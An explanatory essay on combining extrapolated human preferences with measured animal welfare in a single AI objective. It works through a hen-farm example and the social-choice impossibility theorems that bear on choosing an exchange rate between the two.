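# Combining extrapolated human preferences with measured animal welfare in one AI objective

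## What extrapolated human preferences and measured animal welfare each tell an AI

AI alignment is the field that tries to give AI systems the right goals. For a chatbot, this mostly means following instructions sensibly. A much more capable system that could reorganise farming or land use without checking with anyone at each step would need a way to rank whole outcomes from worse to better. Most researchers have tried to base that ranking on human wishes, which means animals matter only as far as people care about them.

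A hybrid objective would count animals directly, in a single goal that counts humans by their extrapolated volition and animals by their hedonic welfare. Extrapolated volition is what a person or group would want if they knew more, thought longer and were more as they wish to be. Hedonic welfare is how good or bad a being's experiences are for it, from suffering through neutral to pleasure. An AI that has to choose between what people would want and what would feel better to hens needs a rate for trading one against the other. It is disputed whether any such rate exists and, if it does, where it could come from.

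For example, ten people might depend on a farm that keeps 100 hens in cages. They can keep the cages, reform the housing at some cost to themselves, or close the business and turn the farm into a sanctuary. Keeping the cages is best for the people, but the sanctuary is best for the hens. The best option overall depends on how much weight the hens' interests get relative to the people's.

### What extrapolation does to a person's wishes

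The idea of extrapolated human preferences comes from *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), in which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky asked what goal to give a superintelligent machine if its programmers have no special claim to moral wisdom. In his starting example, Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He guesses that it is in box A and asks for that box, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky uses "volition" for the sense in which Fred wanted box B all along.

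Yudkowsky then idealizes people in four ways. They know more, as Fred would if someone let him look inside the boxes. They think faster, which Yudkowsky stretches to include thinking better. For example, someone planning to fetch a banana with an elaborate system of ropes would, after another week's thought, see and prefer a simpler way. They are also more the people they wish they were. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve because he hates him, but says that Steve is a danger to others. If Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to outgrow his hatred, Yudkowsky leaves the murder out of Fred's volition. Finally, people grow up farther together, so the AI models them as they would develop among other people, not alone.

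Yudkowsky's later version, *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, idealizes a person in only three ways: more knowledge, more arguments considered, and more self-knowledge with some added self-control. The list no longer includes the social element, but the target is still whatever most existing people would predictably agree on if extrapolated this way.

Extrapolating preferences may not give a clear answer for every person. Yudkowsky names three problems. "Spread" is unpredictability, when the extrapolation could have several outcomes. "Muddle" is self-contradiction, as with someone who would not want a banana if he had one but would complain if he didn't have one. "Distance" is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as he is now. All three reduce the weight the AI gives a wish, and they reduce it faster for wishes to make something happen than for wishes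 to prevent something.

### A number for each person, or one verdict

The hybrid objective has to add the human side to the animal side, and for that it needs quantities. Does extrapolated volition provide them?

In "Coherent Extrapolated Volition" (2004), Yudkowsky roughly accounts for the strength of each person's volition as well as its direction. A minor, muddled preference held by 60% of humanity might lose to a strong, clear preference held by 10%, and he remarks that the variables are "quantitative, not qualitative". A shared wish counts for more when people feel it more strongly or have a more settled philosophy behind it. But he gives no unit for strength and no formula for combining one person's strength with another's. Later in the essay he reclassifies even these loose rules as possible features of a pleasant future society, which might or might not appear in the process that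 the programmers start.

Extrapolating human preferences produces "a single final output decision", or possibly nothing, since Yudkowsky allows that humanity might not want anything coherent on some question. The AI should then leave the matter alone, as it should leave people to choose their own pizza toppings. He is also wary of the mathematics that a sum would require. He writes that human psychology "doesn't run on utility functions", and that merely choosing that formalism introduces some mismatch with how people decide.

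Extrapolated volition can enter the hybrid objective in two ways, only one of which allows it to be added to measured animal welfare. In the other, the AI receives only a verdict. Suppose ten people are asked about their own stake in a hen farm, and all prefer to keep the cages. If the AI receives only that verdict, it can't tell whether a change would ruin them or mildly inconvenience them, so it can't weigh their preference against the hens' suffering. It can only obey the verdict or overrule it. An impossibility theorem from the mathematics of collective choice generalises this worry.

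The hybrid objective instead requires constructing a number for each extrapolated person before the individual volitions merge. It uses Yudkowsky's account of how to idealize people but replaces his account of how to combine them. This is a real departure from the 2004 proposal, and anyone defending the hybrid should acknowledge it. But the rules for combining were the part Yudkowsky was least sure of, so the loss is smaller than it may look.

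### What hedonic welfare is, and what assessors report

Animal welfare, unlike extrapolated human preferences, involves no idealization. A hen's hedonic welfare today is how her day feels to her, regardless of what she would think of it if she were wiser, but this is hard to determine.

Animal welfare scientists look at signs such as injuries, disease, stress hormones, and how much effort a hen will make to reach a nest or somewhere to scratch. According to an explainer from TABLE, a platform for debates about food systems, people who work in the field see its goal as providing evidence on how to assess welfare. The result is often a grade. In the widely used Five Domains model, assessors examine an animal's nutrition, surroundings, health and behaviour, infer its mental state, and grade the severity of any problem from A (none) to E (very severe).

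A letter grade is not yet a number that can be added up. To turn "severe problems with bone fractures, moderate problems with frustration" into a single figure for a hen's welfare, somebody has to weigh bad experiences of different intensity and length against one another. *What would an animal aligned AI be aligned to*, a post from the animal advocacy group Anima International, gives an example of such a weighting: one minute of excruciating pain is as bad as 100 hours of annoying pain, a ratio of 6,000 to 1 per minute. The post presents this as a very specific target of the sort one should feel unsure about, and describes animal ethicists as ranging from divided to clueless on such questions.

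### Why use two different measures

A person's preferences can be satisfied or frustrated without any change in their hedonic state, because preferences are about how the world goes and hedonic state is only about what the person feels. A woman who wants her children to do well after her death gets what she wanted if they do. A man who wants his wife to be faithful does not get what he wanted if she deceives him perfectly, even though his life feels the same as it would if she were faithful.

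Yudkowsky's later text illustrates the conflict with a helper who must choose a pizza topping for someone whose preferences among toppings are circular. He thinks it would be unhelpful to bring pepperoni, the topping that would taste best, if the person is vegetarian. The person's preferences rule out the pepperoni even though a hedonic measure of the meal favours it.

Measuring everyone's pleasure is not enough, because people also want liberty, truth, achievement and loyalty, and would object to an AI that took those away in exchange for comfort. In his 2004 essay, Yudkowsky cites the science fiction story *With Folded Hands* as an example of a future he considers a loss. In the story, robots keep humans from all pain and distress but care about nothing else that humans love.

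One reason not to extrapolate animals' preferences along with humans' is that animals may have no reflective preferences to extrapolate. A hen wants to forage and nest, but it is much less clear what she would want if she knew more and had thought about her life, or whether a creature that could do so would still be this hen in any useful sense. Yudkowsky raises the same doubt about human infants, whose volitions, taken alone, might lack the moral and social complexity to want what adults would call rescue. For mammals, he distinguishes caring about an animal's welfare from giving its extrapolated volition a vote. Someone could fully support the first and still fear the second, because extrapolated animals might have very strange preferences. In his worst case, they outvote humans and choose a world where they rule as gods over other, suffering animals.

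The hybrid objective measures animals' welfare but extrapolates only human preferences. Yudkowsky would not build it, because he wants extrapolated human preferences to determine even how much weight animals' interests get. In 2023, the philosopher Moret proposed extrapolating the preferences of sentient non-humans too.

Faunalytics' research summary *The Overlaps Between Artificial Intelligence & Animal Welfare* lists things an AI might serve: instructions, expressed intentions, revealed preferences, informed preferences, wellbeing, and moral values. Extrapolated volition is an ambitious form of informed preference, and hedonic welfare is one account of wellbeing. The hybrid uses extrapolated volition for humans and hedonic welfare for animals. Faunalytics also notes that animals' behaviour, such as seeking chances to forage and roam, is evidence about what they might prefer. Researchers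 can observe hens' preferences, but the hybrid treats them only as evidence about how a hen feels.

### Three kinds of scale

Whether anyone can add extrapolated human preferences and measured animal welfare depends on what the numbers for each mean. Measurement theorists classify numbers by scale type, according to which statements people can meaningfully make with them.

An ordinal scale shows only order. Finishing places in a race are ordinal. The runner in second place finished after the winner, but the places don't show whether the gap was a tenth of a second or ten minutes. Relabeling first, second and third as 1, 5 and 90 would lose no information. The A-to-E grades of an animal welfare assessment are also ordinal.

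An interval scale, such as temperature in Celsius, also gives the sizes of differences. A rise from 10 to 20 degrees is twice as big as a rise from 10 to 15, and that stays true in Fahrenheit, where the rises are from 50 to 68 and from 50 to 59. But 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10, because zero Celsius is just the freezing point of water. One can rewrite an interval scale by multiplying every number by a positive constant and adding another constant.

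A ratio scale has a true zero, and the only permissible way to rescale it is to change the unit. Weight is measured on a ratio scale. Zero means no weight, and a four-kilogram object is twice as heavy as a two-kilogram one whether we weigh them in kilograms or pounds.

Economists and decision theorists usually treat preference utility as an interval scale because of how they construct it. Suppose one of the ten people on the farm likes the cages best and the sanctuary least. An economist could offer her a choice between the reform for certain and a lottery that gives her the cages with probability *p* and the sanctuary otherwise. She takes the reform when *p* is low and the lottery when *p* is high, and she is indifferent at some value in between. If that value is 0.8, the reform lies 80% of the way from her worst option to her best, so it scores 8 on a scale where the sanctuary scores 0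 and the cages score 10. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that anyone whose choices among lotteries obey a few consistency rules has a utility function like this, and that it is fixed except for the choice of zero and unit.

We could equally score her options 100, 108 and 110, or 0, 80 and 100, since all of these scores describe the same choices. Her zero is only where the scoring starts, not a point at which life is neutral for her or none of her preferences are satisfied.

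Pleasure and suffering seem to lie on either side of a real neutral point, an experience neither good nor bad for the one who has it. If so, hedonic welfare has a ratio scale, and it makes sense to call one pain twice as bad as another. This is a common assumption, not an established finding. Nobody can yet show where a hen's neutral point lies. The Anima International post gives a 10% probability that hens in battery cages have lives that are good on balance.

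### The formula and the three options

With one utility for each person and one welfare figure for each animal, the hybrid objective is a sum:

W = (u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ) + k × (h₁ + h₂ + … + hₘ)

Here each *u* is one person's extrapolated preference utility, each *h* is one animal's hedonic welfare, and the exchange rate *k* is the number of units of one person's preference utility that equal one unit of one animal's hedonic welfare. The AI should pick the option with the highest W. If *k* is 0, animals have no weight of their own.

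Governments already do something close to that. Dusel and Wieck, who study how to value animal welfare in money, report that most cost-benefit analyses of policy either ignore effects on animals or count them in terms of their value to humans. For farm animals, this often means counting changes in producers' costs and revenues. A direct animal term with a positive *k* would depart from this practice.

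In the farm example, the people's utilities cover only their own income, food and costs. These utilities exclude any concern for the hens for now, because including it would raise the separate problem of counting the hens twice. All ten people have the same utilities, and all 100 hens have the same welfare.

| Option | Each person's utility | Each hen's welfare | Ten people | 100 hens | W |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
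| Keep cages | 10 | −6 | 100 | −600 | 100 − 600k |
| Reform | 8 | −1 | 80 | −100 | 80 − 100k |
| Sanctuary | 0 | +2 | 0 | +200 | 200k |

Moving from Keep to Reform lowers the people's total by 20 units, 2 each, and raises the hens' total welfare by 500 units, 5 each. The two options tie when 100 − 600k = 80 − 100k, so k = 0.04. Moving from Reform to Sanctuary lowers the people's total by another 80 units and raises the hens' by another 300. Those options tie when 80 − 100k = 200k, so k = 80/300, or about 0.27.

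Keep therefore has the highest W when *k* is below 0.04, Reform when *k* is between 0.04 and about 0.27, and Sanctuary when *k* is higher. That means Reform is best when one unit of a person's utility is worth between 3.75 and 25 units of hen welfare. At *k* = 0.1, for instance, W is 40 for Keep, 70 for Reform and 20 for Sanctuary.

The middle band is fairly wide, with its top almost seven times its bottom. This is mildly encouraging, because people who disagree about *k* by a factor of three or four could still agree on Reform. But the width depends on these particular numbers. If each person lost 6 units from the reform instead of 2, Reform would tie with Keep at *k* = 0.12 and with Sanctuary at about 0.13, leaving almost no room for compromise.

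The choice of zeros doesn't affect the ranking when every option has the same people and the same 100 hens, because only differences between options matter. For example, adding 5 to every person's utility under all three options raises each W by 50 and leaves the ranking unchanged. The hens' true zero matters when options change the number of hens, because the AI must then decide whether an extra hen's life adds to W or subtracts from it. Real farm reforms often change the size of the flock.

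The choice of units affects which option a given *k* favours. Scoring each person from 0 to 100, so that the options get 100, 80 and 0, changes nobody's preferences, but it moves the thresholds to 0.4 and about 2.7. A *k* of 0.1, which favoured Reform before, now favours Keep. So no one can defend a value of *k* without saying which scales it connects. The interval construction does not fix the size of a person's unit, and no lottery offered to her can show how it compares with a hen's.

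A similar gap exists among the ten people. Adding their utilities assumes that one unit is as large for one person as for another. This is an assumption about comparability, or whether we can compare levels or differences in one being's numbers with those in another's. The example assumes comparability among the people and among the hens to focus on the link between the two groups, but both assumptions need justification.

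### How recent AI writing weighs people against animals

AI researchers and companies wrote about animals more directly in 2025 and 2026 than before, but hardly any of them propose a number for *k*. Anthropic is the furthest from proposing a formula, since its *Claude's Constitution* (2026) generally favours good values and judgment over strict rules and decision procedures. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026), whose contributors include staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, holds that alignment must explicitly weigh human prosperity against the flourishing of animals. It points to structured frameworks for assessing animals' wellbeing but does not propose a rate. *AI Alignment* (Tse, Moret, Ziesche and colleagues, 2025) argues for preventing harm to animals where this does not involve significant costs. This limit on cost can decide cases without *k*. On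 the farm, it would favour Reform over Keep if 2 units out of 10 is an insignificant cost to a person. Otherwise it would leave the hens in their cages, however many there were. In a 2026 reply to critics, whose abstract appears on PhilPeople, the same four writers describe the restriction to "basic" concern as pragmatic and not a matter of principle.

The Anima International post comes closest to raising the question of what *k* should be. Its writer asks how much weight is appropriate, and on which animals, and tentatively suggests a formula in which an animal's capacity for welfare grows with its number of neurons raised to some power. The writer then doubts whether the formula is sensible, and cites a colleague's estimate that a human's capacity is between one and about 100,000 times a chicken's. Even a precise figure for that ratio would not be *k*, because *k* has to compare a hen's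 feelings with a human's preferences rather than with a human's feelings.

In *Speciesism in AI* (2025), Jotautaitė and colleagues gave language models dilemmas between saving humans and saving dogs or pigs. The models consistently chose to save one human over many animals, and did so more strongly than human participants, although most of them scored as slightly less speciesist than the average person on a standard attitude questionnaire. A model's stated attitudes are evidently a poor guide to the trade-offs it makes. *Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight* (2026) makes a related criticism of earlier tests of models' attitudes to animals, which score written answers and so don't show whether a model with tools would act on its stated concern. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) tried to change models' attitudes by training them to associate the idea of a helpful AI assistant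 with compassion towards animals. The researchers chose this subject partly because so little existing training covers it that the effects are easier to see.

In this group, only *Utility Engineering* (2025) works out a formula for exchange rates. It infers utilities from the choices that language models make between outcomes of the form "N units of X", such as a number of lives in a given country. For each good, it fits a curve in which utility grows with the logarithm of N, then calculates how much of one good a model treats as equal to a given amount of another. Any good can be the unit of comparison, including goats. The method could produce an exchange rate between hens and people, but that rate would describe how a model tends to choose. The choices of OpenAI's GPT-4o implied a much lower value for lives in the United States than for lives in China, and a lower value for lives in China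 than for lives in Pakistan. The paper calls such results morally concerning, so it can hardly be recommending them as exchange rates.

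## The argument that without a common scale one side must decide everything

The strongest argument against the hybrid objective is that its two inputs share no unit, so an AI can't get *k* by estimating how strongly the people would want each option and how the hens would feel under each, then adding everything up. That would be the obvious way to find *k*, since recent writing on AI and animals offers almost no values for it. Without a common unit, and given a few other conditions that look hard to reject, any rule for combining the inputs has to ignore either the people or the hens.

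### One farm in three sets of units

If the AI adds the farm's numbers as they stand, it is in effect setting *k* at 1. Keeping the cages then scores 100 − 600 = −500, the reform scores 80 − 100 = −20, and the sanctuary scores highest, at 200.

But the unit of hen welfare is arbitrary, so an assessor could just as well use a unit 100 times larger. Each hen's welfare would then be −0.06 in the cages, −0.01 after the reform and 0.02 in the sanctuary. The 100 hens together would contribute −6, −1 and 2, and Keep would win with a total of 94. With a unit ten times the original size, Reform would win.

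| Unit of hen welfare | Keep cages | Reform | Sanctuary | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −500 | −20 | 200 | Sanctuary |
| 10 times larger | 40 | 70 | 20 | Reform |
| 100 times larger | 94 | 79 | 2 | Keep cages |

The hens feel the same in every row. If the AI adds the raw numbers, whoever picked the measuring unit has decided what happens to the farm, probably without knowing it.

Giving one unit of hen welfare the same weight as one unit of a person's utility is meaningful only once someone has decided how large the units are. Every row of the table already weights the units equally, so telling the AI to be impartial in this way would not help choose between the rows.

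### What a ranking may take into account

The general form of this complaint comes from the economist Amartya Sen. In *Information and invariance in normative choice* (2011), he observes that any principle of choice uses some types of information and ignores others, and that one can assess a principle by looking at what it leaves out. His example in *The Informational Basis of Social Choice* (2011) is majority voting, which uses people's votes but takes no direct account of how rich or poor they are, or how strongly they prefer one option. Giving the AI only the ten people's verdict on the cages had the same problem.

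In his earlier lecture *On Weights and Measures* (1977), Sen described the usual conditions on social rankings as ways of ruling out the use of some information. If a ranking has to stay the same whenever a certain fact changes, it can't depend on that fact. This lets us state precisely that people's utilities and hens' welfare share no unit.

The people's numbers support statements such as "for this person, the reform lies 80% of the way from the sanctuary to the cages". The hens' numbers support statements such as "this hen suffers six times as much in a cage as she would after the reform". Neither set supports the statement "this hen's suffering in a cage is greater than this person's loss from the reform", so a ranking that depended on such a statement would use information that the inputs don't contain.

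Informational invariance provides a test for this: the ranking must stay the same when the numbers are rewritten on an equally good scale. One can multiply a person's utilities by any positive constant *a* and also shift them, but one can only multiply a hen's welfare by a positive constant *c*, not shift it. If nothing links the people's unit to the hens' unit, *a* and *c* can vary independently. The raw sum fails this test, as the table shows. The sum with any other fixed positive *k* also fails.

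Under the same test, the lotteries that reveal a person's utilities are less useful than one would hope. Suppose a person scores the cages at 10 and the reform at 8. Multiplying her numbers by 50 and subtracting 400 gives 100 and 0, which describe her preference between the two options just as well. If the AI compares these options by looking only at how everyone fares under them, it therefore has no basis for treating her loss as mild. *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being* (Blackorby and Bossert, 2004) shows more generally that when nobody can compare one individual's numbers with another's, interval scales add nothing to plain orderings for this kind of ranking.

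That extends a theorem Kenneth Arrow published in 1951. In Blackorby and Bossert's version, a ranking of this kind can meet two mild requirements only if a single individual decides everything. The ranking must favour changes that benefit everyone, and it must not change abruptly when someone's welfare changes slightly. Sen showed that moving from orderings to interval scales doesn't help (quoted in Baccelli, 2022, *Interpersonal Comparisons of What?*). His solution was to compare different people's welfare.

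### The theorem for two groups

The farm example already allows comparisons among the ten people and among the 100 hens, and lacks only a way to compare people with hens. One might hope that the comparisons within each group would be enough to avoid a dictator.

Comparing utilities within each group can avoid an individual dictator but not a dictatorial group. Weymark and Khmelnitskaya (2000), in *Social choice with independent subgroup utility scales*, studied populations in which utilities may be comparable within subgroups but never across them. They proved that any continuous ranking that favours changes benefiting everyone depends on the utilities of just one subgroup. Their result covers ordinal and interval scales, so it doesn't cover a farm where the hens' welfare is measured on a ratio scale. *Social Welfare Orderings for Different Subgroup Utility Scales* extends it to combinations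 that include ratio scales.

In *Multidimensional Concepts and Disparate Scale Types*, Hedden and Nebel (2024) restate the result for any concept with several dimensions, such as democracy or biodiversity. One of their examples is a person's welfare, if it consists partly of pleasure, which might have a ratio scale, and partly of preference satisfaction, which might have only an interval scale. The hybrid objective has the same pair of scales, except that the pleasure and the preferences belong to different beings.

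Their version of Anna Khmelnitskaya's theorem concerns rules that take in everyone's numbers and return a ranking of at least three options. The ranking has to be transitive (if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C) and complete (any two options compare somehow). On the farm, the theorem's conditions would be:

- Unrestricted domain: the rule returns a ranking whatever the people's utilities and the hens' welfare turn out to be.
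- Pareto indifference: if every person and every hen fares equally well under two options, the options tie.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: how two options compare depends only on how the people and hens fare under those two, and not on any third option.
- Weak Pareto: an option under which every person and every hen fares better ranks higher.
- Continuity: if one option is better than another, it stays better after small enough changes in how anyone fares.
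- Informational invariance across subgroups: the ranking stays the same if somebody rewrites the people's numbers in an equally good scale, or the hens' numbers, or both, with no link between the two changes.
- Weak subgroup nondictatorship: neither the people's numbers nor the hens' numbers fix the whole ranking by themselves.

No rule satisfies all seven conditions. Any rule that meets the first six must violate the seventh, so one group's numbers determine every comparison and the other group's numbers don't even break ties.

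Reform, the compromise on the farm, can't come first under any rule that meets the other six conditions, however little the people would lose and however much the hens would gain. If the rule follows the people's numbers, Keep wins, because all ten people like it best. If it follows the hens' numbers, Sanctuary wins. The size of the flock doesn't matter either, so a rule that follows the people's numbers for 100 hens would also follow them for 100 million.

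In the formula, *k* must be either zero or infinite. Any other value is an amount of one thing per unit of another, so it changes when the units change, while zero and infinity stay the same. The theorem leaves open whether the people or the hens decide, though someone who prefers Yudkowsky's original proposal, which in effect sets *k* at zero, can read it as an argument for that proposal.

The outcome is even worse without comparisons inside each group. If the ten people are the deciding group and nobody can compare their utilities with one another, one of the ten decides for everybody. Hedden and Nebel call the theorem "an incredible result", because a factor that never affects a ranking is hardly a factor in it.

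### Proof for one person and one hen

The smallest case, with one person and one hen, shows why this happens. An outcome is a pair (*u*, *h*), where *u* is the person's utility and *h* is the hen's welfare. The hen's zero is her neutral point. The person's zero is arbitrary, so we set it at the person's situation today and call (0, 0) the neutral outcome. Unrestricted domain, Pareto indifference and independence together let us rank these pairs directly, without considering which options produced them.

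In the outcome (1, −1), the person gains and the hen loses. Multiplying the person's numbers by 100 and the hen's by 0.01 turns this into (100, −0.01). Multiplying the person's by 0.01 and the hen's by 100 turns it into (0.01, −100). Both changes leave (0, 0) unchanged, so by invariance all three outcomes must compare with the neutral outcome in the same way. The right multipliers can turn (1, −1) into any other mix of a human gain and a hen loss, so every such mix is better than neutral, every one is worse, or every one ties with it.

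The person and the hen both fare better in (2, −1) than in (1, −2), so weak Pareto ranks (2, −1) higher, and the two outcomes can't both tie with (0, 0).

**If every mix is better than neutral, the person decides.** In this case (0.01, −100) is better than neutral, and so is (0.0001, −100), and the same holds for any gain to the person, however small. Then (0, −100) can't be worse than neutral, because by continuity the outcomes closest to it would be worse too. It can't be better either, because then some outcome like (−0.0001, −100) would also be better, although both the person and the hen are worse off there than in neutral. So (0, −100) ties with (0, 0), and the hen's agony doesn't affect the ranking. The person's scale has no fixed zero, so shifting it gives the same result at every level of her utility.

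The hen's pleasures don't count either. Suppose (0, 1) were better than neutral. By continuity, the hen's pleasure would outweigh some tiny loss to the person, and by rescaling, any pleasure would outweigh any loss. Then (−100, 0.01) would be better than neutral, and so would (−100, 0.0001) and every smaller pleasure, so by continuity (−100, 0) could not be worse than neutral. But the hen's suffering doesn't count, so (−100, 0) ties with (−100, −1), which is worse than neutral for both of them. This is a contradiction, so the person's utility alone determines the ranking.

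**If every mix is worse than neutral, the hen's welfare decides the ranking.** In this case, (100, −0.01) is worse than neutral, and so is (100, −0.0001). By the same reasoning about limits, (100, 0) ties with (0, 0), so the person's gains make no difference when the hen is at her neutral point.

One more step shows that the person's gains also count for nothing when the hen's welfare isn't zero. Suppose the hen is at −6 and a gain to the person does matter, so that (1, −6) is better than (0, −6). By continuity, (1, −6) is also better than some outcome in which the hen is very slightly better off, say (0, −5.9). Shrinking the person's numbers towards zero shows that (0, −6) ties with (0, −5.9). Rescaling the hen's numbers then shows that cutting her suffering by this fraction never makes a difference, and repeating the cut brings her suffering as close to zero as one likes. So (0, −6) ties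 with (0, 0). Shifting the person's scale by 1 shows that (1, −6) ties with (1, 0), which also ties with (0, 0). So (1, −6) is no better than (0, −6), which contradicts the assumption. The same steps work when the hen's welfare is positive.

Hedden and Nebel's general proof starts with outcomes in which everyone within a group fares equally well, so that each group behaves like one individual. It then bounds each unequal outcome between one where everyone in the group fares as well as its best-off member and one where everyone fares as badly as its worst-off. The farm example requires only the first step, since all ten people have the same utility and all 100 hens have the same welfare.

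### Giving up one of the conditions

An impossibility theorem can be a reason to abandon a project or to drop one of the theorem's conditions. Most of the conditions have critics, but it's less clear that dropping them helps in the case of farm animals.

The first half of the proof doesn't use continuity. Without it, a tiny human gain with a huge hen loss must still compare with the neutral outcome in the same way as a huge human gain with a tiny hen loss. Dropping continuity lets the losing group break ties. The AI could put the people first and consider the hens only when the people are indifferent, which philosophers call lexical priority. Some people may well think this is the right place for animals, but exact ties are rare. If the reform cost each person 0.001 units instead of 2, the AI would still keep the cages.

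Hedden and Nebel describe a cleverer rule in which the groups take turns. Applied to a farm, and assuming that people's levels of utility are comparable with one another, it would first compare the utility of the worst-off person under each option. It would break a tie by comparing the hens' total welfare, then the utility of the second-worst-off person, and so on. Neither group has complete priority, but the slightest fall for the worst-off person still outweighs any gain to any number of hens, which Hedden and Nebel find too extreme for most purposes. They also show that a similar problem arises if the ranking has to satisfy even a very weak continuity requirement. If it must be continuous only at the neutral outcome, and must favour any change that benefits someone and harms nobody, there is still a group whose shared gain makes an outcome better than neutral whatever happens to everybody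 else.

If the AI gives up completeness, it can rank one option above another only when every person and hen agrees. This is safe, but the AI couldn't rank the three options on the farm, because the people and the hens rank them in exactly opposite orders. It could still reject an option that was worse for everyone, such as leaving the cages in disrepair.

Giving up transitivity lets the AI use majority voting, with one vote for each person and each hen. The 100 hens would then outvote the ten people on every question, even if the hens had little at stake and the people had a great deal. Voting also discards the information about intensity that made utilities and welfare scores attractive.

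An AI has to choose what to do, but it doesn't strictly need a full ranking to do so. Nebel (2024), in *A choice-functional characterization of welfarism*, shows that a planner's choices can depend solely on how well off each individual is without maximizing any ranking. So one can give up the ranking and still hold that only the people's and hens' interests matter. This loosens the framework but doesn't provide a way to weigh those interests. Hedden and Nebel suspect, but don't prove, that a similar impossibility holds for rules that choose without ranking.

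Unrestricted domain seems easier to reject, since there is only one actual farm and the rule may not need to work for every imaginable pattern of utilities. Arrow gave part of the reply, which is that nobody knows in advance what the utilities will be. This applies strongly to an AI that would make many decisions about many farms. Hedden and Nebel also point out that the theorem has a version for a single set of facts. That version requires enough variety among the options and a ranking that depends only on how the beings fare. Someone could reject the second requirement by arguing, say, that caging an animal is wrong even apart from how the animal feels. But the AI would then have to weigh that consideration too, and it has its own problem of scale.

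Economists have had more success by dropping independence of irrelevant alternatives. Baccelli reports that most social choice theorists now see two ways to avoid Arrow's result, either by making comparisons between people or by letting third options affect how two options compare. He thinks the two are less distinct than this suggests, because using third options tends to bring in comparisons between people indirectly. Rules that rescale each side by its own best and worst options rely on information about third options.

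The remaining condition to reject is that well-being can't be compared between the groups. Historically, the main lesson of Arrow's theorem was that such comparisons are needed. Blackorby and Bossert conclude that reasonable principles require comparisons of well-being between individuals. Their chapter covers only humans, but they remark that sentient animals also have experiences and that social evaluation can take account of their interests. If units of the people's utility can be compared with units of the hens' welfare, the sum with a fixed *k* satisfies every condition on the list except invariance between the groups, which no longer applies in its original form.

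Hedden and Nebel are doubtful about this move when the dimensions differ in kind. Comparing two people's welfare at least compares welfare with welfare, but they find it nonsensical to compare how much a person knows with how much pleasure she feels. The hybrid objective seems to fall between these two cases. How strongly a person wants to keep her income and how badly a hen feels in a cage are different kinds of thing, but they are less remote than knowledge and pleasure, since a person can have both preferences and feelings and can trade one against the other. The two may also be partly comparable, which would rule out some values of *k* without determining a single one.

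Asserting comparability makes the hybrid possible by assuming a link that the two inputs didn't contain. Roberts (2006), in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach*, adds that even with full comparability, workable rules are insensitive to a range of questions about distribution. With a fixed *k*, for example, the farm formula treats five units of suffering for one hen as no worse than one unit for each of five hens.

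### A new unit or a real change

The best reply is to challenge the invariance condition. Everyone agrees that the AI's ranking shouldn't depend on whether an assessor writes −6 or −0.06 for the same suffering. But the proof uses invariance to draw a conclusion about different amounts of suffering. It moves from (1, −1) to (0.01, −100) and treats these as two outcomes on one scale, where the second is far worse for the hen and hardly benefits the person. They would trivially rank alike if they were one outcome described in two sets of units, but there is no obvious reason why two different outcomes should.

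Sen noticed in 1977 that if everyone's welfare number doubles, everyone may be better off, or somebody may have halved the unit of measurement. The numbers are the same either way, so a rule that uses only the numbers must treat both cases the same way. *Measurement Scales and Welfarist Social Choice* (Morreau and Weymark, 2016) quotes Sen's passage at length.

Morreau and Weymark give an example with two people. Option *x* gives them welfare of 40 and 70, and option *y* gives them 50 each. Society goes by total welfare unless someone would fall below a minimum of 25, in which case it gives priority to the worst off. It therefore prefers *x*, with 110 against 100. Now suppose everyone's welfare really falls by half, so that *x* gives 20 and 35 and *y* gives 25 each. One person would be below the minimum under *x*, so society prefers *y*.

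Finally, suppose someone also halves the unit of measurement. The people are just as badly off, but the numbers return to 40 and 70 for *x* and 50 and 50 for *y*. Society should still prefer *y*, because a new unit changes nothing real. Independence of irrelevant alternatives, in its usual form, requires it to prefer *x*, because the numbers are the same as at the start. Nothing is wrong with society's rule, but the usual framework can't express it, because a minimum of 25 makes sense only in a particular unit.

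The same thing happens in the proof for one person and one hen. The harmless part of invariance lets an assessor rewrite (1, −1) as (0.01, −100) in different units. The other conditions then require the AI to treat that pair identically everywhere, even in the old units, where it describes a much worse life for the hen. Each requirement is reasonable under one reading of the numbers, but the readings are incompatible.

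Morreau and Weymark propose giving the rule the scales along with the numbers. Independence and the Pareto conditions then apply only to comparisons on the same scales, and invariance applies only when the scales change but the facts don't. In earlier work that Hedden and Nebel build on, Nebel replaces the numbers with quantities such as 5 kilograms or 2 degrees Celsius. Switching to pounds changes the number 5 but not the mass. In this framework, a hen's welfare is an amount of good or bad experience, which an assessor can describe with different numbers on different scales.

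Once the inputs are quantities, any change in them is a real change, not just a change of units. The old invariance condition then requires the ranking to stay the same under certain real changes, which looks much less attractive. On the farm, the AI would have to rank the three options the same way even if every hen's feelings were 100 times more intense, or 100 times fainter, while the people's interests stayed the same. Almost anyone who cares about hens at all would want the ranking to depend on how intense their feelings are.

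Eggs can have a price even though money and mass have different units. A farmer who sells eggs at 4 dollars a kilogram can charge about 1.81 dollars a pound instead, and the eggs cost the same. Likewise, if the unit of hen welfare is 100 times larger, a *k* of 0.1 in the farm's original units becomes a *k* of 10. Keep then scores 100 − 10 × 6 = 40, Reform 80 − 10 × 1 = 70 and Sanctuary 10 × 2 = 20, the same as before.

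### Combining the inputs without finding a rate

This reply seems right as far as it goes. The theorem shows that no positive rate is possible if one insists that real changes in intensity on one side never matter. It doesn't show that an AI can't combine people's preferences with hens' welfare.

However, buyers and sellers set the price of eggs, and the reply gives no source for *k*. Hedden and Nebel use a toy rule to illustrate what becomes possible. The rule measures each dimension in multiples of a reference amount for that dimension, then adds up the multiples. They pick the reference amounts by hand and stress that the rule is only an illustration.

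On the farm, one rule could give equal weight to the suffering of one caged hen, which is 6 units, and half of one person's loss from the reform, which is 1 unit. Then *k* is about 0.17, and Reform wins. Another rule could give the hen's suffering the same weight as the whole gap between the sanctuary and the cages for one person, which is 10 units. Then *k* is about 1.7, and Sanctuary wins. Both rules satisfy all the remaining conditions. Their results no longer depend on the choice of units, but they do depend on which amounts somebody decided to treat as equal.

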